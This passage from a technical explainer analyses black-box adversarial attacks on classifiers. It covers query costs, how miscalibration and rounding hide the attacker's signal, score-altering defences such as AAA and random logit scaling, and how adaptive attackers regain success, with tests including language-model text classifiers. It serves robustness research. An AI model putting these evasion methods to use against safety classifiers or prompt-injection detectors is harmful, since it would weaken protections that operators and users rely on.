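An attacker can also estimate a score from labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, the 2018 paper that introduced the NES attack, does this by adding random noise to many copies of an image and querying each copy. With $n$ noisy copies, the surrogate score for target $t$ is the share that the model labels as $t$:

$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{label}(x + \delta_i) = t\right]$$

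Here $\delta_i$ is the noise on copy $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the label is $t$ and 0 otherwise. If the service labels 30 of 50 noisy copies of an image "sofa", the score is 0.6. A change that moves the image deeper into the sofa region raises the score, even though the image's own label stays the same. The attacker can then treat this score as if the service had returned it and estimate its gradient.

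Estimating the score from labels takes many queries because of sampling error. Near a score of 0.5, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.07 for 50 copies. Reducing it to 0.01 takes 2,500 queries at a single point. A gradient estimate with 50 directions and 50 copies for each would also take 2,500 queries. The score is flat wherever all the copies get the same label, so the attack has to start from an image of the target class and stay near the boundary.

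The surrogate score measures how much of the image's neighbourhood belongs to the target class, not how confident the model is. The score would be 1 whether the model gave "sofa" a probability of 0.51 or 0.99 throughout the neighbourhood.

### BlackboxBench's comparison

BlackboxBench (Zheng et al.) tests score-based and label-only attacks on the same CIFAR-10 networks. It allows 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 100,000 for targeted ones, and averages query counts over successful attacks only. The table gives the ResNet-50 results for Square Attack, for PPBA (another random search, and the fastest score-based attack without a substitute model), and for the label-only attack without a substitute model that has the lowest mean query count. Each cell shows the mean number of queries, then the median and the success rate.

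| Goal and bound | Square Attack | PPBA | Best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, per-pixel | 79 (26; 98.6%) | 65 (16; 99.1%) | Sign Flip: 203 (120; 100%) |
| Untargeted, Euclidean | 586 (185; 98.2%) | 323 (122; 99.1%) | Triangle Attack: 487 (225; 100%) |
| Targeted, per-pixel | 605 (389; 100%) | 490 (267; 100%) | RayS: 1,982 (1,254; 100%) |
| Targeted, Euclidean | 3,123 (992; 91.8%) | 2,076 (711; 92.8%) | Triangle Attack: 4,268 (2,780; 92%) |

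The label-only attacks needed 1.5 to 4 times as many queries as PPBA on average, and their median query counts were 1.8 to 7.5 times as high. Across the four ordinary networks on the leaderboard, the same attacks needed 1.1 to 4.9 times as many queries as PPBA on average.

The saving is largest on easy images. In the first row, PPBA needed a median of 16 queries and Sign Flip 120. Sign Flip's median was 120 on all four networks, which suggests that it needs a fixed number of queries to get started. But Sign Flip never failed, and the censored means are closer, at about 154 for PPBA, 203 for Sign Flip and 218 for Square Attack.

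The choice of attack matters at least as much as access to probabilities. In the first row's setting, HopSkipJump took 1,906 queries on average, more than nine times as many as Sign Flip, and succeeded on only 91 per cent of images. Among score-based attacks, NES took 395 queries, six times as many as PPBA.

Label-only attacks succeeded more often than score-based ones on two networks trained on adversarial examples. In untargeted attacks on one of these networks under the per-pixel bound, the score-based Square Attack and PPBA fooled it on 53 and 58 per cent of images, while the label-only Sign Flip and RayS fooled it on 77 and 79 per cent. Access to probabilities can't itself put an attacker at a disadvantage, because the attacker can ignore them and run RayS. Either the score-based searches get stuck on such networks, or the tests treated the two kinds of attack differently.

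Some entries also look like copying errors, so small differences on the leaderboard mean little. GeoDA, a label-only attack, has the same mean, median and success rate on ResNet-50 under both bounds in the untargeted tests. One targeted attack has a mean of 126,788 queries, above the limit of 100,000.

Using a substitute model can completely hide how many queries probabilities save. MCG, a score-based attack that uses a substitute model, had a median of one query in the untargeted per-pixel tests, so its first attempt usually worked, before it had any scores to learn from. Under the Euclidean bound, the label-only attack CISA averaged 256 queries with a substitute model, fewer than PPBA needed with probabilities.

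The attacks in BlackboxBench date from 2017 to 2023. Newer label-only attacks may have narrowed the gap, since some, such as the one in *Hard Label Based Small Query Black Box Adversarial Attack* (2024), are designed for small query budgets.

### A fixed bound or the smallest distortion

A score-based attack such as Square Attack stops at its first success within a fixed bound, while many label-only attacks start from a success and use their whole query budget to shrink the change to the image. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, every attack therefore succeeded on every image, and only the distortion differed. On ResNet-50, their attack had an average distortion of 7.0 after 71,100 queries, 4.7 after 127,086 and 3.1 after 237,342.

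Andriushchenko and colleagues report an average of 287 queries for Square Attack on ResNet-50 under a Euclidean bound, over images that all the compared attacks solved. The ratio of 127,086 to 287, which is more than 400, likely overstates the saving from probabilities, because the larger number comes from one of the first label-only attacks and includes queries made to keep shrinking changes that may already have been inside the bound.

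Judging both families by distortion would be just as unfair to Square Attack, which gains nothing from a change smaller than the bound.

BlackboxBench reduces this problem by reporting success rates for label-only attacks too, but it still judges some of them by a measure they weren't designed to minimise. Zheng and colleagues ran most attacks under both Euclidean and per-pixel bounds, even those designed for only one. An attack that minimises Euclidean distance can steadily reduce it and still fail a per-pixel test because a few pixels change too much. To study the effect of the query budget, Zheng and colleagues plotted distortion for label-only attacks and success rates for score-based ones, so we can't calculate a ratio of query counts from those curves. A fairer test would use the same images and bound for both families, and record how many queries each attack needs to find a misclassified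 image within that bound.

### When the service returns only the top classes

Many services return a label and a few of the highest probabilities. Two are enough for an untargeted margin. With only one, the attacker sees the true class's probability $p_y$ until the attack succeeds, and can use cross-entropy but not the margin. With $K$ classes, the strongest rival has at least an equal share of the remaining probability and at most all of it, so the probability margin lies in the range

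$$2p_y - 1 \;\le\; p_y - p_r \;\le\; p_y - \frac{1-p_y}{K-1}.$$

For the cat photograph, the range is 0.55 to 0.70, and the true margin is 0.60. The attacker again risks class drift without the exact margin.

Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to services that return only the top class and its score. Their version beat the previous attack for such services but mostly lost to a label-only attack. Since the attacker sees the label as well as the score, this result reflects how little work has gone into attacks that use partial outputs. A better attack could use both, for example by choosing promising directions with the score and testing them with the label.

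A targeted attacker can lose the signal completely when the service returns only the most probable classes. Suppose it returns the top two for the cat photograph, cat at 0.774 and lynx at 0.173, and the attacker's target is sofa. If the probability of sofa rises from 0.014 to 0.030 and that of fox falls from 0.039 to 0.023, the response stays the same. Random targets on ImageNet usually start with such low probabilities that a top-five list would almost never include them.

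The NES paper avoids this problem by starting from an image of the target class, so the target is already on the list. The attacker alternates between moving the image closer to the original and raising the target's probability, always keeping the target on the list. The attacker can then use probabilities throughout, but has to bring the image inside the bound, as in a label-only attack.

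## When do poorly calibrated probabilities make the objective fail?

Poor calibration alone does little harm to a margin objective. The objective fails when the returned probabilities are so close to 0 and 1, or to each other, that rounding hides which of two candidates is better. Extreme miscalibration is a common cause, but a well-calibrated model that is almost always right can also return such probabilities.

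### Wrong confidence, right order

A fixed temperature divides every log-probability margin by the same number, so a random search that uses this margin makes the same decisions on an overconfident model as on a calibrated one, provided that the outputs are precise. This doesn't hold if the temperature changes between queries, as it does in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence that rescales the logits at random.

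*PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports that temperature scaling roughly halved the calibration error of two detectors of malicious prompts without reordering the inputs or changing any decision at a threshold of 0.5.

Mild miscalibration made no difference in a white-box experiment on ImageNet. Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, attacked a network trained on adversarial examples. A temperature of 1.124 cut the network's expected calibration error from 5.5 to 1.6 per cent. Its accuracy under attacks with random targets was 57.0 per cent whether or not the attacker applied this temperature first.

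With more than two classes, temperature can change how cross-entropy ranks candidates, even without rounding. The untargeted objective is

$$\log p_y = -\log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)/T}\Bigr).$$

At low temperatures, the class with the smallest gap contributes most of the sum, and cross-entropy ranks candidates almost as the logit margin does. For the cat photograph, lynx contributes 77 per cent of the sum at $T = 1$ and more than 99.9 per cent at $T = 0.2$. An overconfident model could therefore reduce class drift if its outputs were precise enough. At very high temperatures, all the wrong classes count almost equally, and the objective ranks candidates by the true class's logit minus the average logit, which makes drift more likely.

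### Where the digits run out

The limits are easiest to work out for two classes. Let $m$ be the logit margin after the service divides the logits by its temperature. The true class then has probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$ and the other class has probability $1/(1+e^{m})$.

| Margin $m$ | Rival's probability | What rounding removes | Temperature that brings a margin of 4 to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
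| 9.9 | 0.00005 | At four decimals, the output becomes 1.0000 and 0.0000 | 0.40 |
| 17.3 | 0.00000003 | In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability becomes exactly 1 | 0.23 |
| 104 | about $10^{-45}$ | In 32-bit arithmetic, the rival's probability becomes exactly 0 | 0.04 |

The 32-bit numbers just below 1 are $2^{-24}$ apart, so any probability within half that distance of 1 rounds to 1. This happens once the logit gap $m$ reaches about 17.3, where $e^{-m} = 2^{-25}$ and $m = 25 \ln 2$. Software that adds up the exponentials in 32 bits before dividing can produce a 1 at a slightly smaller gap, about 16.6. The rival's probability stays above 0 at much larger gaps because 32-bit numbers are more finely spaced near 0. The very confident CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier has a median logit gap of 14.4, which is lost when probabilities are rounded to four decimals but still detectable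 in 32 bits.

If a service runs at a temperature of 0.2, an image with a logit margin of 4 has a scaled margin of 20, and the rival's probability is about 0.000000002. A change to the image that lowers the logit margin from 4 to 3.8 lowers the scaled margin from 20 to 19, but in 32-bit arithmetic the probability margin is exactly 1 before and after the change.

Square Attack keeps only strict improvements, so it would discard this change. A single square would register as progress only if it brought the original margin below about 3.5, or below 2 if the service printed four decimals. An attacker who accepted ties would make random changes until one happened to be large enough. Gradient estimation would return a slope of exactly zero unless its probes were large enough to cross the same limit.

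The log-probability margin works in the 32-bit case. The logarithm of 1 is 0, and the logarithm of the rival's probability rises from −20 to −19, so the margin falls from 20 to 19. At four decimals, the rival's probability is zero both times, so the margin is infinite for both candidates. Random search can't rank them, and gradient estimation subtracts infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Adding a tiny constant to each probability avoids the error message, but both candidates then get the same finite score.

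Rounding makes the signal coarse before it disappears. With four decimals, the rival class's probability is printed as 0.0001 for every margin between about 8.8 and 9.9. The log-probability margin computed from the printed values stays at 9.2 throughout that range and drops to 8.5 when the printed probability changes to 0.0002.

### Probabilities that are almost equal

An underconfident model creates ties around one half instead of around 1. When $m$ is small, the true class's probability is approximately

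$$p_y \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{4}.$$

When probabilities are rounded to four decimals, both classes have 0.5000 once $m$ falls below 0.0002. An image with an original margin of 4 reaches that point at a temperature of 20,000. In 32-bit arithmetic, the limit for $m$ is about 0.0000001, and the same image would need a temperature above 30 million to reach it.

Taking logarithms doesn't help when the model is underconfident. Both classes then have probabilities near one half, where 32-bit numbers are spaced much further apart than they are near zero, and the rounding errors carry over into the logarithms. An overconfident model instead gives the rival class a tiny probability, which 32-bit numbers store precisely.

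### Recovering the signal

An attacker with full-precision probabilities can recalibrate them without seeing the logits. To apply a further temperature $T$, the attacker raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1:

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}$$

In the example with a margin of 20, $T = 5$ restores the original probabilities of 0.982 and 0.018, and the probability margin then changes visibly between candidates. Zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so this step can't recover a rival class's probability if the service has rounded it to zero.

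| Service returns | Overconfident model | Underconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | Logit margin works | Logit margin works |
| 32-bit probabilities | Log-probability margin works until the rival's probability is 0 | Precision falls steadily as the probabilities approach one another |
| Four decimals | No signal once the rival is at 0.0000 | No signal once both classes are at 0.5000 |

In the cases without a signal, the attacker can try larger changes or switch to a label-only method.

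### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence, made attacks fail in this way. The developer trains a network with its softmax at a high temperature, such as 100, and labels the training images with that network's output probabilities. The developer then trains a second network of the same size on those labels at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 for deployment.

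Carlini and Wagner explain why this stopped existing attacks. During training, the softmax divides the second network's logits by 100, so the network learns logits about 100 times as large. The absolute values of an image's logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the temperature was set back to 1, most of the wrong classes' probabilities were so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounded both them and the gradients to 0.

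The designers of defensive distillation reported that, on MNIST, attacks succeeded 91 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, 24 per cent at 5 and 0.5 per cent at 100. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which uses a hinge on the logit margin, succeeded every time at 100. For random targets, distillation raised the mean Euclidean distortion only from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. An older attack that had stalled with cross-entropy worked again with a better objective, or when the logits were divided by the distillation temperature.

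Saturation did not explain every failure. One attack that already used logits failed because it weighted changes in every logit equally, even for classes with no realistic chance of being predicted. The fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, still failed after the logits were divided by the temperature, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

These were white-box attacks, but a score-based attacker would see the same rounded outputs. Taking logarithms would often not help, because the rival class's probability would already have been rounded to zero. For example, multiplying a logit margin of 5 by 100 gives a rival probability of about $10^{-217}$, far below the smallest positive 32-bit floating-point number.

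### Raina and colleagues' text classifiers

The most direct evidence on how a classifier's confidence affects an attack's search comes from text classifiers. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) changed only the temperature of trained classifiers and then attacked them. Their main experiment used DeBERTa, a language model they had trained to label Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative.

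They ran four attacks. TextFooler ranks the words of a review by their influence on the model's output, then replaces them with synonyms in that order. PWWS also replaces words but ranks them differently, and BAE uses another language model to generate the replacements. DeepWordBug alters characters within words. The table gives the model's accuracy on the texts each attack produced, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Accuracy on the original reviews was 89.0 per cent throughout.

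| Model | BAE | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 20.11% |
| Overconfident | 37.71% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 65.60% |
| Overconfident, recalibrated | 31.39% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 21.64% |
| Underconfident | 31.21% | 20.98% | 25.17% | 32.18% |
| Underconfident, recalibrated | 31.52% | 21.89% | 27.58% | 31.52% |
| Underconfident, temperature tuned on attacks | 31.44% | 17.82% | 20.86% | 21.98% |

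Inflating the model's confidence tripled its accuracy under TextFooler, and recalibration brought it back to exactly 17.82 per cent. To recalibrate, Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that best fitted a set of labelled reviews. They then attacked the recalibrated model and tested the resulting texts on the original one. Any text that fools one model also fools the other, because the two always give the same label.

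Recalibration did not work on the underconfident model. Its average confidence was 50.00007 per cent before recalibration and 50.00004 per cent after, so the fitting had hardly changed the temperature. Raina and colleagues suggest that gradient descent has difficulty finding the right temperature because the useful values lie in a narrow range, between 0 and 1. Their other method, which searched directly for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective on a validation set, restored nearly all of the attacks' strength.

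The pattern was similar for two other language models, RoBERTa and BERT, and in tasks with more classes. On AG News, which sorts news articles into four topics, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 32 to 85 per cent with the overconfident model and to 59 per cent with the underconfident one. On tweets labelled with one of six emotions, it rose from 6 to 17 per cent with the overconfident model and to 7 per cent with the underconfident one.

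### Why temperature affected a two-class search

None of these experiments tested a margin directly. Raina and colleagues used the default settings of TextAttack, a library of text attacks, whose untargeted score is 1 minus the true class's probability. With two classes, this score ranks candidates in the same order as a probability margin, so the film review results should carry over to that margin when the attack only compares scores. The news and emotion results carry over less directly because those tasks have more than two classes.

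With two classes, however, temperature can't reorder candidates in exact arithmetic either, so an attack that only compares scores should have made the same decisions on the ordinary and the overconfident model. The likely explanation is rounding or a step in the attack that depends on the size of the scores. This is an inference, but Raina and colleagues attribute the effect to a narrow range of confidence that gives the search a noisy signal.

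Their appendix provides a way to check this by comparing the order in which an attack ranks each review's words on the two models. The average rank correlation was 0.29 for TextFooler and 0.28 for PWWS, where 1 would mean an identical order. Some of TextAttack's ranking methods remove or mask each word in turn and sort the words by the resulting score alone. Without rounding, the correlation for these methods should be exactly 1, but when scores round to the same number, the order of the tied words is arbitrary.

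PWWS also depends on the size of the scores. It applies a softmax to the scores from masking each word, then multiplies each result by the best score that any replacement for that word achieves. Temperature can therefore change its ranking even without rounding. But the correlation for TextFooler was almost as low, which suggests that rounding was the main cause of the low correlations in both attacks.

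The recalibrated results fit this account fairly well. After recalibration, accuracy under BAE and TextFooler exactly matched the ordinary model's, while accuracy under PWWS differed by 0.03 points and under DeepWordBug by 1.5 points. Rounding in the overconfident model can't explain the DeepWordBug difference, because recalibration acted on the logits before any rounding.

32-bit rounding can matter even when average confidence is 99.98 per cent, because the least certain reviews have the most effect on that average. The gap to 100 per cent had shrunk from 2.92 points to 0.02. If logit margins are spread fairly evenly near the decision boundary, that gap is roughly proportional to the temperature, which suggests a temperature of about 0.01. At that temperature, 32-bit rounding would give a confidence of exactly 1 to any review with an original margin above 0.17. TextAttack's *classification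 goal function* does apply softmax in PyTorch's standard 32-bit floating-point numbers.

Rounding also explains why underconfidence did less harm on the film reviews. The underconfident model's average of 50.00007 per cent is about 12 steps of 32-bit arithmetic above one half, so the attacker still gets some signal, though a poor one, before the label changes.

### Recalibration as a check on robustness claims

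A developer can produce this effect by accident. Raina and colleagues noticed it in DDi-AT, a method that trains a classifier on adversarial examples and rescales every gradient to the same length. The rescaling made the model extremely confident, and it did the same when added to ordinary training.

| Training method | Accuracy under TextFooler | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, rescaled gradients | 47.2% | 18.8% |
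| DDi-AT | 56.5% | 18.4% |
| PGD adversarial training, rescaled gradients | 58.0% | 17.7% |
| PGD adversarial training, normal gradients | 19.9% | 19.9% |

Without recalibration, the second and third methods would look about three times as robust as an ordinary model. Recalibration removes only the apparent gain that came from extreme confidence. The last row is a control, which shows that recalibration doesn't lower every model's accuracy.

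Raina and colleagues recommend recalibration in every robustness evaluation for this reason. It takes little effort, and against an online service it requires only ordinary queries on unaltered texts. Tuning the temperature on attacks works in more cases but requires many similar queries, which the service's operator may notice. In their experiments, however, the attacker had the logits. For an overconfident model, full-precision probabilities would often be enough instead, but if the service returns only two or four decimals, the model could still appear robust.

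The method of recalibration also matters. Platt scaling, which fits more parameters than a single temperature, gave unstable results. On the underconfident model, it raised accuracy under TextFooler to 70 per cent, with a standard deviation of 18 points, so a badly fitted correction can make a model falsely appear robust, which is the problem recalibration is meant to fix. Attacking an ordinary model and reusing the adversarial texts on the overconfident one is also a poor substitute for recalibration, since it left DDi-AT with 52 per cent accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 18 per cent after recalibration.

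Some gains in robustness remained after recalibration. Raina and colleagues trained a classifier at a temperature of 200, again with rescaled gradients, and recalibrated it before the attack. Accuracy under TextFooler was 26.8 per cent, compared with 18.8 per cent for the same training at a temperature of 1. They suggest that the high temperature forces the network to move the logits of different classes further apart. There was no such gain on the full AG News dataset, where accuracy under TextFooler fell from 29.5 to 23.5 per cent at a training temperature of 20.

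All these experiments measured accuracy under attack, so they don't show how many extra queries a successful attack needs when the model is partly saturated. Text attacks replace whole words or characters, so their steps may cross a flat region more easily than the small changes of an image attack.

### Recent tests on image classifiers

A white-box experiment on images shows a similar gap between objectives. Xuan, Yang and Li (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification and Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks at different temperatures and attacked them all at a temperature of 1, with a per-pixel bound of 8/255. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10:

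| Training temperature | No attack | Cross-entropy attack | Carlini and Wagner's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 0% | 19.2% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 30 | 95.3% | 91.1% | 43.4% |
| 100 | 95.1% | 94.3% | 37.3% |

The cross-entropy attack almost stopped working as the training temperature rose from 10 to 30. Carlini and Wagner's attack, which normally uses a logit margin, still fooled the network on most images. Anyone who tried only the cross-entropy attack on the network trained at temperature 100 would have thought the network almost perfectly robust.

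Xuan and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the lack of a leading wrong class, which makes the cross-entropy gradient point towards all the wrong classes at once. Saturation is another possible explanation. Training at a high temperature and then running at temperature 1, as in defensive distillation, inflates the logits, which can make the probabilities of all the wrong classes tiny. The untargeted cross-entropy gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so it can then round to zero.

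The networks had no such robustness to targeted attacks, which fits both explanations. At high confidence, the target's cross-entropy is close to a logit gap, so its gradient doesn't shrink. Dividing the logits by the training temperature before an untargeted attack would help distinguish the two explanations, because it would remove the saturation.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports a related effect in model inversion, an attack that tries to reconstruct private training images from a classifier. Lowering the temperature of an ordinary model cut the attack's accuracy from 90 to 56 per cent without changing any predicted label. Raising the temperature of a defended model from 4 to 35 increased the attack's accuracy from 29 to 84 per cent. The defended model was then slightly less confident on unfamiliar images than the ordinary model, but the attack still worked slightly less well on it,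 so overconfidence was only part of the defence.

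## What happens when a service deliberately alters its scores?

An overconfident model can accidentally hide the margin from an attacker, and a service can do so deliberately by changing its scores before returning them. The best of these defences cut Square Attack's success rate by half or more while leaving the predicted label unchanged or nearly so. Because they alter the attacker's measure of progress without moving the decision boundary, they also test how far an attack depends on the margin.

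### Answers that vary at random

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied a service that adds fresh Gaussian noise to the image at every query. An attacker who wants to know whether a change $\mu u$ lowers the objective $f$ then sees

$$f(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - f(x+\nu v_2),$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the service's noise and $\nu$ is its strength. Suppose the noise moves each reading of the margin by about 0.1 (one standard deviation). A change that truly lowers the margin by 0.1 then looks harmful 24 per cent of the time, and one that lowers it by 0.01 looks harmful 47 per cent of the time. Small steps suffer most, so the ratio of $\nu$ to $\mu$ decides how well the defence works.

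The results fit this account. With $\nu = 0.02$, SimBA, which takes small steps, failed on 55 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, up from 4 per cent. Square Attack's failure rate rose only from 2 to 12 per cent. Both attackers could tune their step size and average several answers. Qin and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that noise reverses a comparison. *Dashed Line Defense* objects that a defender needs a lower limit, because an upper limit can't show that the attacker makes any mistakes.

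*Random Logit Scaling* (July 2026) multiplies all the logits by a random number $m$, drawn afresh for each query, and leaves the image unchanged. This is equivalent to using a random temperature of $1/m$, so the label never changes. If $m$ lies between 0.5 and 10, the cat photograph's logit margin of 1.5 can appear as any value from 0.75 to 15. If the attacker makes one new query with this photograph and one with a changed version whose true margin is 1.4, the changed version appears to have the lower margin only 54 per cent of the time.

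Altered scores harm random search more because it compares each new reading with the best one so far. After one unusually low draw of $m$, even a real improvement is unlikely to beat that reading. If the true margin barely moves, the search accepts a change only when $m$ reaches a new low, which happens about ten times in 10,000 queries.

On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a ResNet-18, a per-pixel bound of 0.05 and 10,000 queries, Square Attack's success rate fell from 100 per cent to 59.9 per cent with that range of $m$, and to 43.1 per cent with a range of 0.5 to 1,000. On all 10,000 test images, the rates were 69.3 and 53.0 per cent. The differences between the two samples are too large to be sampling error, so the size of the effect is uncertain by about ten points.

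Many of the remaining successes probably needed no guidance from the scores. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Square Attack had a success rate of 48.5 per cent under the wider range, and its successes took 14 queries on average. The opening stripes or the first few squares must have pushed most of these images over the boundary, which the attacker can detect from the label alone. In a further test of the wider range, success was 44.5 per cent after both 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and rose only to 46.2 per cent after 10,000.

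### Fixed maps from true to displayed margin

A service can also mislead a search without any randomness. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (a different group from the one behind ZOO), divide the logit margin into intervals of width $\tau = 6$ and reverse its slope inside each one. For a true margin $l$ in an interval with midpoint $a$, the linear version of their defence, AAA, aims to display

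$$a - (l - a) = 2a - l.$$

The sine version displays $l - 0.7\,\tau \sin(2\pi(l-a)/\tau)$, which reverses the slope only in the middle of the interval and has no sudden jumps. In both versions, the service adjusts the logits in up to 100 small steps, trying to bring the margin close to the displayed target and the top probability close to a calibrated value.

*Dashed Line Defense* (February 2026) breaks the map into pieces instead. Within each interval, the displayed margin switches between a rising line and a falling line every 0.12 units of true margin. In the first interval, with the published settings, the two lines are $1.8 + 0.7l$ and $1.8 - 0.3l$. The table gives the target margins, leaving out AAA's adjustment for calibration:

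| True logit margin | AAA, linear | AAA, sine | Dashed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.6 | 2.5 |

On the dashed line, the service reports a margin of 3.9 for an image whose true margin is 3. It reports 0.6 for a worse image, whose true margin is 4, so the search accepts that image. Every positive true margin below 4 is reported as more than 0.6, so the search will then reject all real progress unless a single change flips the label.

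AAA's main test used a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 with a per-pixel bound of 8/255. After 2,500 queries of Square Attack, the linear version of AAA still had an accuracy of 80.59 per cent, compared with 67.44 per cent for adversarial training, 49.15 per cent for input noise and 0.09 per cent for the undefended network. AAA's accuracy had already fallen to 81.36 per cent after 100 queries, so the next 2,400 lowered it by less than one percentage point. The comparison with adversarial training favours AAA, however, because adversarial training removes some adversarial examples, while AAA leaves them all in place and makes them harder to find from the scores.

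Chen and colleagues also ran Square Attack with three objectives on two networks trained on adversarial examples. The figures are accuracy after 2,500 queries, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with AAA | ImageNet | ImageNet with AAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit margin | 69.7% | 82.9% | 51.1% | 59.7% |
| Probability margin | 69.4% | 82.7% | 50.6% | 57.9% |
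| Cross-entropy | 71.2% | 82.6% | 52.8% | 58.0% |

Without AAA, both margins beat cross-entropy by 1.5 to 2.3 points. This comparison directly tests the plain probability margin in random search, where it did at least as well as the logit margin. Networks trained this way are usually less confident, so the rival class's probability is probably large enough to influence the search. With AAA, changing the objective gains an attacker less than two points. AAA targets the margin, but cross-entropy is computed from the same altered scores.

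The dashed line did about as well as AAA's linear version against an ordinary Square Attack. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a bound of 0.05 and 2,500 queries, it raised accuracy under attack from 1.6 to 72.3 per cent on a WideResNet-50 and from 15.1 to 91.0 per cent on MaxViT-T, a newer network that uses attention. AAA's linear version scored about one point higher on both, but the jumps matter against attackers who adapt.

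*Dashed Line Defense* also proves a limit for a version that picks one of the two lines at random. If each change moves the true margin by less than $\epsilon$, and the picked line is the rising one with probability $p$, an ordinary search succeeds with probability at most

$$p^{\lfloor (\tau - \epsilon)/\epsilon \rfloor},$$

however many queries it makes. For $\tau = 6$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $p = 0.5$, that is about 1 in 2,000. Yet Square Attack still fooled the defended WideResNet-50 on 27.7 per cent of images. The proof assumes that the original margin is at least $\tau$ and that no single change moves it far. Many photographs start closer to the boundary, and Square Attack's opening stripes can change the margin a great deal at once.

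### Turning the gradient

AAA changes the margin without looking at how the image affects it. Javeri and colleagues (October 2026) use the network's own gradients, which the service can compute because it has the weights. Their defence, Gradient Confusion, looks for altered probabilities $\tilde p$ that solve

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \langle \nabla f, \nabla \tilde f \rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|p - \tilde p\|_1 \le 0.5.$$

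Here $f$ is the true probability margin and $\tilde f$ is the margin the attacker computes from the altered probabilities. The inner product falls as the two gradients turn away from each other. The exact problem is circular because the altered scores determine the gradient they are meant to turn. Javeri and colleagues therefore assume that the altered logits change with the image in the same way as the original logits. If the alteration changes the top class, a final step restores the original one.

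Gradient Confusion cut Square Attack's success rate on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 from 99.38 to 30.71 per cent, with a bound of 0.05 and 1,000 queries. In the same test, the attack's success rate was 43.4 per cent against AAA's sine version and 47.3 per cent against random scaling with the narrower range. AAA did better on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet transformer, where Square Attack succeeded on 26.7 per cent of images, compared with 33.8 per cent against Gradient Confusion.

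The angle between the gradients probably explains only part of this. Javeri and colleagues prove that, for very small steps, a random search has at least about a $\theta/180$ probability of making the wrong decision, where $\theta$ is the angle in degrees. Over 100 iterations on ten CIFAR-10 images, the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees for Gradient Confusion and mostly 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. Those angles imply wrong decisions about 15 and 5 per cent of the time respectively, which should slow a search but not stop it. Sudden jumps in the scores between nearby images probably explain much of the rest in both defences.

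### Calibrated scores can still mislead

The July 2026 tests measured calibration and Square Attack's success on the same ResNet-18:

| Defence | Expected calibration error | Square Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68% | 100% |
| AAA, sine | 2.20% | 45.8% |
| Input noise, strength 0.01 | 3.02% | 89.8% |
| Input noise, strength 0.02 | 4.54% | 79.0% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 4.01% | 59.9% |
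| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 4.48% | 43.1% |

AAA improved calibration and random scaling made it worse, but with the wider range the two defences stopped Square Attack about equally often. Calibration error is therefore a poor indicator of whether the scores can guide a search, because it is averaged over many images, while the attacker needs the scores to rank two nearly identical images correctly.

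The number of classes also gives AAA some room. If the top class has probability $p$, at least one half, the logit margin over the runner-up can lie anywhere in the range

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \;\le\; l \;\le\; \log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log(K-1),$$

depending on how the other $K - 1$ classes share what is left. At a confidence of 0.95, that is 2.9 to 5.1 with ten classes and 2.9 to 9.9 with a thousand. The service can move the margin within this range without touching the stated confidence. Beyond it, the two aims conflict and the service has to compromise. Chen and colleagues found that settings which favoured the defence also raised the calibration error. AAA's better calibration comes from the temperature scaling built into it, and reversing the margin contributes nothing to that.

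The wider random scaling gives a calibration error of 4.48 per cent. The network classifies 95.53 per cent of the test images correctly, so its calibration error would be 4.47 per cent if it assigned a confidence of 1 to every prediction. The defence has evidently pushed almost every confidence to nearly 1. On ImageNet, where a ResNet-50 is wrong about a quarter of the time, the same setting could bring the calibration error close to 25 per cent.

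### When the attacker adapts

Attackers who suspect a defence and adjust to it regain part of their success. If the service randomises its scores, they can query each candidate repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging ten answers per candidate raised Square Attack's success against the narrower random scaling from 40 to 55 per cent, and averaging 100 raised it to 74 per cent. However, every extra answer uses up query budget. In tests by Qin and colleagues with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries, averaging ten answers per candidate cut Square Attack's failure rate on CIFAR-10 from 30.1 to 12.1 per cent, but NES failed slightly more often on ImageNet because it had fewer steps left.

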